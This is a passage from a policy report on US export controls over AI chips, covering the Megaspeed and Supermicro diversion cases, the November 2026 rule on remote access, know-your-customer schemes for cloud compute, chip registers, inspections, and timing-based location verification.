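A shortfall does not prove diversion, because some chips may have been in transit, in a warehouse or in an unfinished building, and the two totals may refer to different dates. In Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips could have gone to China.

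On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of publicly describing their investigation into Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed to check whether the goods were there and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

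On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. Officials will refuse these companies a licence by default. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule contains no finding that diversion took place. An official committee can list a company on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires.

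Singapore started its own investigation in February 2025. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), so it is investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Police found too little evidence to charge Huang, who left the company in August 2025, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The authorities complained of limited help from abroad, having received little information in response to their 2025 request about the server maker Supermicro (Koh, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, 2026). Their inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

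Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If outsiders can verify that census, it would be better evidence than anything now public. The existing inventory came from Nvidia, which had sold hardware to the company.

### The Supermicro case and other prosecutions

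In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with a US server manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Another, the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial is due in March 2027.

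The $2.5 billion is the alleged value of all the servers sold to a front company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors expressly trace only $510 million worth of them to China, all from April and May 2025. They also say most of the servers went there, reasoning that the front company could not have stored or used so many. The same comparison of purchases with capacity drew attention to Megaspeed, which appears to be a different company. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt and makes it very hard to argue that no conspiracy existed, but it doesn't bind Liaw or settle the total.

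Courts have so far confirmed much smaller quantities. A plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced charges against a fifth person and two more companies in the same case. These charges concern false statements to suppliers, so a conviction would not by itself show where the servers went.

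Investigators usually discovered these large cases through the buyer rather than through a search at the border. The buyer had ordered more than it could use, and the orders appeared in the manufacturer's sales records. After identifying one such company, investigators could review its earlier purchases. But discovery often came too late to stop the goods. In the Supermicro case, Commerce had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, but by then, if the prosecutors are right, servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars were already in China. Without location verification, a way to confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, inspectors can establish only what was in the building on the day they visited.

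### Nvidia's reply, and what smuggling costs the buyer

Nvidia has long said that smuggling is marginal. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted its AI chips. The company has since argued that a data centre built from smuggled parts makes no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia provides service and support only for authorised products. It also says it complies with the rules and can't see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels.

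Sun's plea and the Hao Global case have made the first claim out of date. The last one is only partly convincing, because Nvidia keeps a no-sell list and counted the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. According to Epoch AI, one broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the equipment to check that it was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

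The economic argument is stronger. Smuggled chips sell in China for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though reported mark-ups vary, with 28% in one case and 100% in another. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost, so paying 1.5 to 2 times as much for it would raise the total by 40 to 80%. The buyer also gets no warranty and may have to wait for small batches from several brokers. A company that could buy openly would not accept these terms.

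Buyers who cannot do so have accepted them on a large scale. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the United States was also blocking the H20. The B200, the newest model on sale, was the most sought after and one of the easiest to find. Demand seemed to ease after Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July, although China then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. As in Russia, the controls raised prices and reduced quantities but did not stop the trade.

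## Renting chips abroad and checking who the customer is

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand without breaking US law, which was cheaper and safer than buying the same chips from smugglers. With this kind of remote access, the customer sends its data and training software over the internet, the chips train the model, and the customer downloads the finished weights. A new US rule restricts large rentals by Chinese companies. It can work only if cloud providers find out who their customers are, and a safety regulator trying to trace training runs abroad would need much the same information.

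### Why renting was lawful

US export law developed around goods that cross borders. It covers sending a chip from Taiwan to Shenzhen, and also letting someone abroad download controlled software. When a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip does not move. The BIS opinions described earlier, which date back to 2009, left such rentals outside the chip controls, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

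Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian cloud company without one.

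### Kimi K3 and the Commerce Department's review

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within days Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. He wrote that it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation.

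The law treats Kratsios's two claims about chips differently. If Moonshot acquired the servers, the seller needed a licence. If Moonshot only used servers that another company ran in Thailand, it may have done only what BIS had allowed since 2009. Kratsios did not name the Thai party, so outsiders could not check which had happened.

A few days later BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese AI firms get access to Nvidia hardware abroad. Officials were compiling two lists of countries, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). One covered countries with black markets that send restricted chips to China, and the other covered countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely. Remote use was legal, which made it an unusual subject for enforcement officers.

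US policy had been inconsistent up to that point. Commerce had shelved several draft rules, including one that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. President Trump had also allowed exports to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that his own officials said was being smuggled. As Stanciuc notes, it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, since its powers grew out of controlling physical goods.

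The House of Representatives has passed a bipartisan bill to give BIS that authority. The Senate had not passed it by August, and apparently still had not by mid-November, when *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a pending Senate bill. By then the administration had decided to act without the bill.

### What the November rule covers

On 16 November Commerce published a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for a BIS rule. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

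BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the chips used for remote access rather than declaring remote access to be an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

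A data centre that takes on such customers after installing its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS relies on its established power over goods by regulating what happens to the chips, which should make the rule easier to defend if the Senate never passes the bill.

Wiley reads the rule as narrowing, but not fully reversing, BIS's earlier position on cloud computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule took effect. Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand falls in that period.

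The licence requirement begins above 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS scores a chip by multiplying the operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and so scores about 16,000, which puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. That many chips would draw about 0.75 MW and take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Few companies below the limit could train a frontier model in a useful time. Chips in separate data centres count together if the centres are networked to share work as a single system.

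The rule's other main part, which revives an idea Commerce had shelved, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports. An American lab could therefore still train in Malaysia to avoid a safety rule, but the reports should give US officials some record that they would otherwise lack of the chips American companies receive there.

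The rule affected business within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the $10 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the deal would have bought 15 million chip-hours, or about 1,700 chips for a year. Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. It had already set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, as Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

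### Arguments for and against closing the gap

Supporters of the rule argue that controlling chips achieves little if the same companies can use them remotely. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, described this as "simply renting what they can't buy". BIS (2026) similarly says it wants to align the rules for remote access with those for shipments. Kimi K3 strengthens this argument if Moonshot did train it on rented Blackwell chips. But the public record does not show how much of the training took place in Thailand, or how much worse the model would have been without those chips.

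*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes the best-developed argument against a complete ban, although it also calls for more oversight. It points out that a government cannot recall a chip after export or control what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time. A ban would give up that control. American cloud companies and chip makers could also lose market share while Chinese companies develop their own hardware or find access elsewhere.

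The November rule is less drastic than the ban Egan and Heim had in mind, because it has a threshold, an exemption and a licensing process. The practical difference depends on how many licences BIS grants. If it refuses nearly all applications, large Chinese customers will move to places where no American official can see their usage or stop it.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that customers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). This second-hand figure covers only the first two weeks or so, and some delayed contracts may go ahead with a licence. It is also a poor measure of Nvidia's own losses, because chips are in short supply and Nvidia can probably sell to someone else what Chinese companies no longer rent. Data-centre owners in Johor or Indonesia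 who built for Chinese customers will find those customers harder to replace.

The risk that customers turn to Chinese chips is small at first, because Huawei makes so few that it could probably sell them all whatever the United States did about rentals. The case for concern is stronger over five or ten years, because developers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips have more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's, and each one that does makes it easier for others to follow.

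Some customers may also turn to smugglers. Downing reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by early November, as chips became harder to rent abroad. The price could have risen for other reasons, but a company that loses a lawful supply would be expected to pay more for an unlawful one. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond by training models in China and running them in foreign data centres, which would put the training where American officials can see least of it.

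### How cloud KYC developed

Enforcing any limit on rentals requires know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which make a business identify its customers and report some of them to the authorities. Banks have long followed such rules. Microsoft and some AI researchers had suggested extending them to computing before Egan and Heim worked out a full scheme in 2023. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify who was using their AI chips.

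Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a compute threshold and revise it as training methods improve. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the United States would persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. The proposal was meant both to close the gap in export controls and to show a safety regulator which developers, including American companies, were training the most powerful models. Later laws have mostly separated these two aims.

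The Commerce Department proposed its own rule in January 2024. It was partly a response to the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021, but the work stalled when the industry objected. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report the training of large models. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected the rule to be final by the end of 2024. It was still a proposal in March 2025, two months after Trump had revoked Biden's order.

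Congress has since taken up the idea in narrower forms. Gottheimer's January 2026 bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give Commerce 180 days to require identity checks. Providers would have to tell the intelligence agencies about customers linked to certain foreign entities, as defined in the tax code. The bill sets no compute threshold and does not require reports on training runs. In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

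The duties that have taken effect came through export controls. Since January 2026, companies applying to sell certain chips to China have had to list the remote users they expect in China, Russia and six other places, and to verify know-your-customer (KYC) arrangements, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The November rule then extended customer checks to data centres around the world.

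| Measure | Who checks | Which customers | Compute needed to trigger it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers and owners | None for identity; left to later rules for training reports | Not final in March 2025 |
| Gottheimer's bill, January 2026 | US cloud providers | Foreign customers | None | Introduced in the House |
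| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | US cloud providers, voluntarily | Those suspected of misuse | None; depends on suspicion | Introduced in the House |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres anywhere | Companies based in or owned from China, Macau and other embargoed countries | About 750 H100s | In force |

A safety regulator would not learn from any of these measures that an American lab had rented 50,000 chips in Malaysia. The 2024 proposal exempted accounts whose customer and owners were all American, and the November rule restricts rentals only when the customer is a company from an embargoed country. A state could use the same checks to enforce a safety rule, but it would have to extend them to its own developers.

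### What each check can detect

The U.S. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required a provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address and telephone number before opening an account. The provider would also have had to record where the customer planned to use the service from and verify the customer's identity through documents or other means. If it could not form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, it would have had to follow set procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account.

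This check makes impersonation harder and catches blacklisted companies that apply under their own names, but it misses a newly registered company with genuine papers that is acting for someone else. The proposal also required a log of the internet addresses from which customers used their accounts. These addresses can reveal that a supposedly Singaporean customer works mostly from Shenzhen, but they can be misleading when users have a reason to hide, as the map of bitcoin mining showed.

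A lab that wants lighter safety rules can hardly disguise itself, because its contracts, investors and customers depend on its name. A reliable list of the companies renting the most compute would be a large improvement for a safety regulator, even if the identity check caught few frauds.

The next check is to identify the customer's beneficial owners. The Commerce proposal defined a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. A company with five equal shareholders would have no beneficial owner by the percentage test, so the provider would have to judge who controls it. The November rule is based mainly on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, although it also requires checks on direct and indirect ownership.

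The tests can produce different results for a company such as Manus, which moved its base from China to Singapore while its Chinese founders stayed in charge. The founders could count as beneficial owners under the 2024 definition, but the result of the headquarters test would depend on whether BIS accepted that the parent company had really moved.

A customer with a domestic address may still be foreign-owned. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reported that two Californian companies that buy Nvidia's AI chips have Chinese parents. One was a preferred partner of Nvidia. The other had changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent, so a provider that searched a blacklist only for the new name could have missed the connection. Tracing ownership through several countries can take the kind of research that journalists did on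 Megaspeed. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, connected the company's corporate records to past Chinese state investment.

Providers would also have recorded the means and source of payment, such as a bank account, card or cryptocurrency wallet. If an unrelated company pays the bill, the provider has good reason to ask questions. If the money comes from a bank account, the bank has usually checked the account holder too. Payment details are less informative when a subsidiary pays from its own account with money that its parent lawfully invested. They are most useful for checking whether the size of an order fits the customer, since a firm with ten employees and no known investors should not be able to pay for 5,000 chips.

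Cloud providers have better information about how much compute a customer uses than about anything else they check, because they charge by the chip-hour. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A customer that rents 5,000 of them for 60 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours and could perform about 10^25 operations, enough to reach the EU's threshold. Even at only $2 an hour, the bill would be more than $14 million, so the provider could hardly mistake the customer for a small one.

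The provider knows the chip-hours exactly but has to estimate the operations. If the chips ran at 20% efficiency, the total would be half as large. If they ran at full speed, which is unlikely, it would be about 2.6 × 10^25. Billing records therefore give a firm upper limit and a rough central estimate. Both would be useful to regulators in Brussels and California, who now rely on developers' own figures. They could ask a developer to explain why it reported 10^24 FLOP for a model when it had rented enough chips for twenty times as much.

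The number of chip-hours a customer rents does not show what the customer is using them for. The same 5,000 chips could train one large model, run hundreds of small experiments or answer questions from the public. Usage patterns may give the provider a clue, because training keeps all the chips busy for weeks while public use rises and falls during the day. But the provider cannot confirm the purpose without information from the customer or access to its software.

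The November rule depends on this distinction. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. A large social media company may run those systems on the same kinds of chips it would use to train a language model. Unless the provider can tell the two uses apart, it will have to rely on what the customer tells it.

A provider also cannot see how much computing its customer rents from other companies, so a developer may stay below each provider's reporting threshold by dividing its work among several. An authority could add up the amounts only if providers also reported smaller rentals, so the threshold for keeping records has to be lower than the amount that causes concern. Egan and Heim recognised this problem and wanted providers to cooperate with each other and with the government. A single training run is harder to divide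 than many separate jobs because its chips need fast links to each other.

Developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, have no outside provider to report them. Egan and Heim suggested that large companies might keep the same records of their internal use, but these records would again be self-reported.

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that knew a foreign customer was going to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking would have had to report the run to Commerce. The report would have included the expected compute, the start and completion dates, details of the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches. Commerce could then have ordered the provider to close a dangerous customer's account. A regulator that received this report before training began would have weeks or months to respond, far more time than investigators had in the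 large smuggling cases.

Much of that information would have come from the customer. Allison and Triolo note that providers can see heavy use of computing capacity but not how a customer tests a model for safety or whether thieves have accessed the model's weights. A provider could therefore check a customer's answer about compute against the bill, but would find it hard to detect a false answer about testing.

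The provider's location also matters. The 2024 proposal covered American companies and services operated in the United States. Three American firms then had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, so a developer that disliked the rules could have rented from a provider in the other third, which is the infrastructural arbitrage described earlier. The November rule makes this harder for Chinese companies because it applies to any data centre with the controlled American chips, whoever owns the building. A safety rule imposed only on American cloud companies would leave the same gap as the 2024 proposal.

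### How banks' experience compares

Banks have applied know-your-customer (KYC) rules for decades but have stopped little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze probably about 0.2% of the criminal proceeds that pass through the financial system. Europol found in 2017 that investigators in the EU followed up only about 10% of the suspicious transactions reported to them.

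Neither figure is a true detection rate. The first counts only money that authorities recovered, so it leaves out criminals whom banks turned away or discouraged. Nobody knows the total amount laundered very well, either. The second depends as much on the number of investigators as on the quality of the reports. A cloud scheme could fail in the same way if providers sent thousands of reports to an office with a dozen staff.

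*Global Shell Games* (2012) tested ownership checks more directly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries such as the United States. These firms were not banks, but a cloud provider that relies on a customer's registration papers depends on how carefully someone else checked them.

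The cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules is noticeable but bearable for banks. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed 11 American banks in 2020 and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. Customer checks would probably also take a larger share of spending at small cloud companies than at large ones. Small companies may also lose more if their questions drive a customer away, since one customer that rents a thousand chips can provide much of their income.

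A cloud scheme should detect large users much more reliably than banks detect launderers. A bank has to find suspicious payments among millions of ordinary ones, and the money may leave in seconds. Few cloud customers rent 750 H100s or more at once, and a large training run takes weeks. If a provider has 200,000 customers and 40 of them rent that many chips, it can visit all 40 and study their accounts in detail. But a cloud scheme has no such advantage in finding out who really owns those customers.

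### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers may not want a provider or the US government to know what they are training. A report on a training run could reveal a company's plans months before a release, and any past security breaches it lists could interest competitors and hackers. Foreign governments also object that Washington could order an American company to cut off one of their firms. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". They compare the dispute with the French reaction to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law on access to data that American companies store abroad.

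Egan and Heim reply that providers already record each customer's usage for billing, so measuring compute requires no new intrusion. This is convincing for chip-hours, but it does not cover the model details and security history that Commerce wanted in 2024, which providers did not already hold.

The proposal's training reports would have affected only the handful of foreign companies able to train the largest models, but its identity checks had no compute threshold and covered even free trial accounts. Many ordinary foreign customers would therefore have had to hand over personal details, although defenders of the proposal also said it would affect only those few companies. A scheme that applied only above the November rule's threshold would avoid most of this, but it would miss customers who divide their work into pieces below it.

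The 2024 text included some protection for the records. Providers had to limit access to staff who needed it, use safeguards such as encryption, and share records with outsiders only where the law allowed. They also had to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed, which helps investigators but leaves more data to steal. Gottheimer's bill would probably strengthen foreign objections, since some customers' details would go directly to American intelligence agencies.

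Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could instead report to their own governments, which would exchange selected information under agreed conditions. Cloud companies would confirm only that the developer had reported. This would address much of the objection about sovereignty among allies. It would also suit safety rules, since a French developer could report a run in Malaysia to a European authority. It would do little for export controls on China, because the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce American limits on its own companies.

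## Tracking where AI chips are

An authority can use customer checks to learn who rents chips, but not to confirm that the chips are where their owner says they are. In the Megaspeed case, investigators were looking for some 50,000 chips that the company had bought but that Nvidia had not found in Megaspeed's data centres. An authority can locate a chip through a register of sales and transfers, a site inspection, or a signal from the chip itself. American lawmakers want to use these tools to enforce export controls, but none of the AI safety rules described earlier requires them.

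### Registers of sales and transfers

A chip register would work much like a vehicle register. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report selling the chip or moving it to another site. Nvidia's sales records already contain the first of these entries. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

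A register records what owners declare. If a company secretly resells 4,000 of its 10,000 chips, the register will still list all 10,000 at the company's address. But investigators can use it to identify the last declared owner, and an owner who lied can be prosecuted for making a false statement. Singapore's cases against server buyers are based on false statements of this kind.

Tracking AI chips requires cooperation from the manufacturer, the resellers and every later owner. That cooperation is easy to arrange with Nvidia but hard with a small trading firm that may close within a year.

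The running costs are probably modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a bill allowing Commerce to demand this information, among other things, would require ten more staff at BIS and cost $12 million up to 2031. It estimates that companies that need no licence would face costs below $214 million a year, because they should already have the information. A full register might cost more, since the bill permits one but doesn't require it.

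### Inspections

An inspector can compare the serial numbers on the machines in a building with a list of what the owner bought. A match proves that those chips were there that day. The inspector needs the data centre owner's permission to enter, and a foreign official also needs the host government's consent, which Singapore gave for the visit to Megaspeed. Nvidia sends its own staff to customers' sites after delivery, which it can arrange by contract without involving a government.

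Most of the cost is labour. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a BIS employee costs an average of $240,000 a year, so two employees spending a week on one site would cost about $9,000, plus travel.

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random from the purchase list, the chance that at least one is missing is

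1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. In the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia had not located about 37% of the chips, a sample of seven would have had a 96% chance. An inspector with a reliable list and access to every site where the chips are supposed to be can therefore notice a large diversion by checking a small sample, though the owner might have an innocent explanation, such as chips in transit.

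In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the American bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, so the owner could get warning. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the bill's wording supports the criticism. Warning matters more when inspectors want to see who is using the chips, or whether the building holds undeclared ones, than when the missing chips are already in China, because the owner would then have to bring those particular chips back in time.

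### Timing a chip's reply

The third method estimates a chip's location from the time a message takes to reach it and come back. Satellite positioning would be simpler, but its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Instead, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server records how long the reply took.

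Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the whole exchange takes T milliseconds, the message and the reply together have covered at most 300 × T km. The chip can be at most half that distance away:

distance ≤ 150 km × T

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so if the whole connection is fibre, the limit falls to 100 km × T. The 150 km figure is safer because it holds even if part of the route is a radio link, which is faster than fibre.

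For example, a chip's owner might say it is in Johor, with landmarks in Kuala Lumpur, Kuching (on Borneo) and Jakarta. The reply times below are invented but realistic.

| Landmark | Distance to Johor | Round trip | Limit at light speed | Limit in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 290 km | 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km |
| Kuching | 740 km | 9 ms | 1,350 km | 900 km |
| Jakarta | 920 km | 11 ms | 1,650 km | 1,100 km |

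The chip must be within all three limits at once. The light-speed limit from Kuala Lumpur rules out China, since even Hainan, the southern island province, is almost 1,900 km away. The fibre limits narrow the area much further. They rule out Kuala Lumpur itself, which is about 980 km from Kuching and 1,180 km from Jakarta. That leaves the southern end of the Malay peninsula, Singapore and some nearby parts of Indonesia. The three measurements are consistent with the owner's claim, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish Johor from Singapore.

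Real replies are always slower than the theoretical minimum, because cables take detours, network equipment holds messages briefly and the chip needs time to sign. An owner could also slow the replies on purpose. If *a* is the extra delay in milliseconds, the limit becomes 150 × (T + *a*) km, so each added millisecond raises it by 150 km. In the example, ten extra milliseconds would raise the Kuala Lumpur limit to 2,100 km, and the server could no longer exclude Hainan. The delay would only make the result inconclusive, and AI Frontiers notes that a suspiciously wide range of possible locations would itself be a reason to investigate.

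Delaying a reply cannot make a distant chip look near. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a message takes more than 8 milliseconds each way even at the speed of light. For its reply to arrive 4 milliseconds after the server sends a request, a chip in Shenzhen would have to reply before the request was sent. It couldn't prepare the reply in advance, because the random number is different each time.

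This guarantee applies to whatever holds the secret key, so if somebody took the key out of the chip, the timing would no longer show where the chip was. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and would be very difficult to remove. A state with specialised tools might still manage it, but to equip a large data centre it would have to remove the keys from thousands of chips. The method is therefore stronger against large diversions than small ones.

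The chip maker has to supply the software, and the data centre's operator has to let the messages through. The host government doesn't need to admit any foreign officials, so an authority could use this method in countries that would refuse inspections.

### The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's tool

A small team has shown that the timing method works on an H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that the team were generalist software engineers who built their prototype in a few weeks from publicly available software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that they used servers rented from Google.

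The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, puts the median accuracy of such methods at about 60 miles, which corresponds to about one millisecond of unexplained delay in fibre. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best achievable figure at about 20 miles. Either figure is enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen, but not to tell one Johor data centre from its neighbour. The prototype established that an ordinary H100 can do this for a cooperative owner, but it is much weaker evidence that the check would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

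Landmarks have to be close to the main data centres to give tight limits. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is about the price of 100 to 500 H100s. IAPS researchers also suggest that the necessary update to the chips' built-in software, or firmware, might cost less than $1 million. An authority that rented existing servers, as the H100 team did, could spend less. These figures exclude the cost of staff to follow up failed checks.

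Nvidia now has its own product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips and confirm the chips' identity. It also uses communication delays to estimate where they are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips as Megaspeed did, to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and covers more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025.

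Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. It announced the requirement three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate, so it had a strong incentive to promise something. Some of its partners may still comply willingly. A sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers, but that his firm would gladly install the tool if that helped it get chips approved.

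### The Chip Security Act

The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. A group led by the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster introduced a House version on 15 May. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The text published by the House Select Committee on China defined this broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee added on-site audits as an example. The same month, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

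The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to the record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for that purpose on 28 June. It lists several mechanisms from which Commerce can choose, including:

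- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
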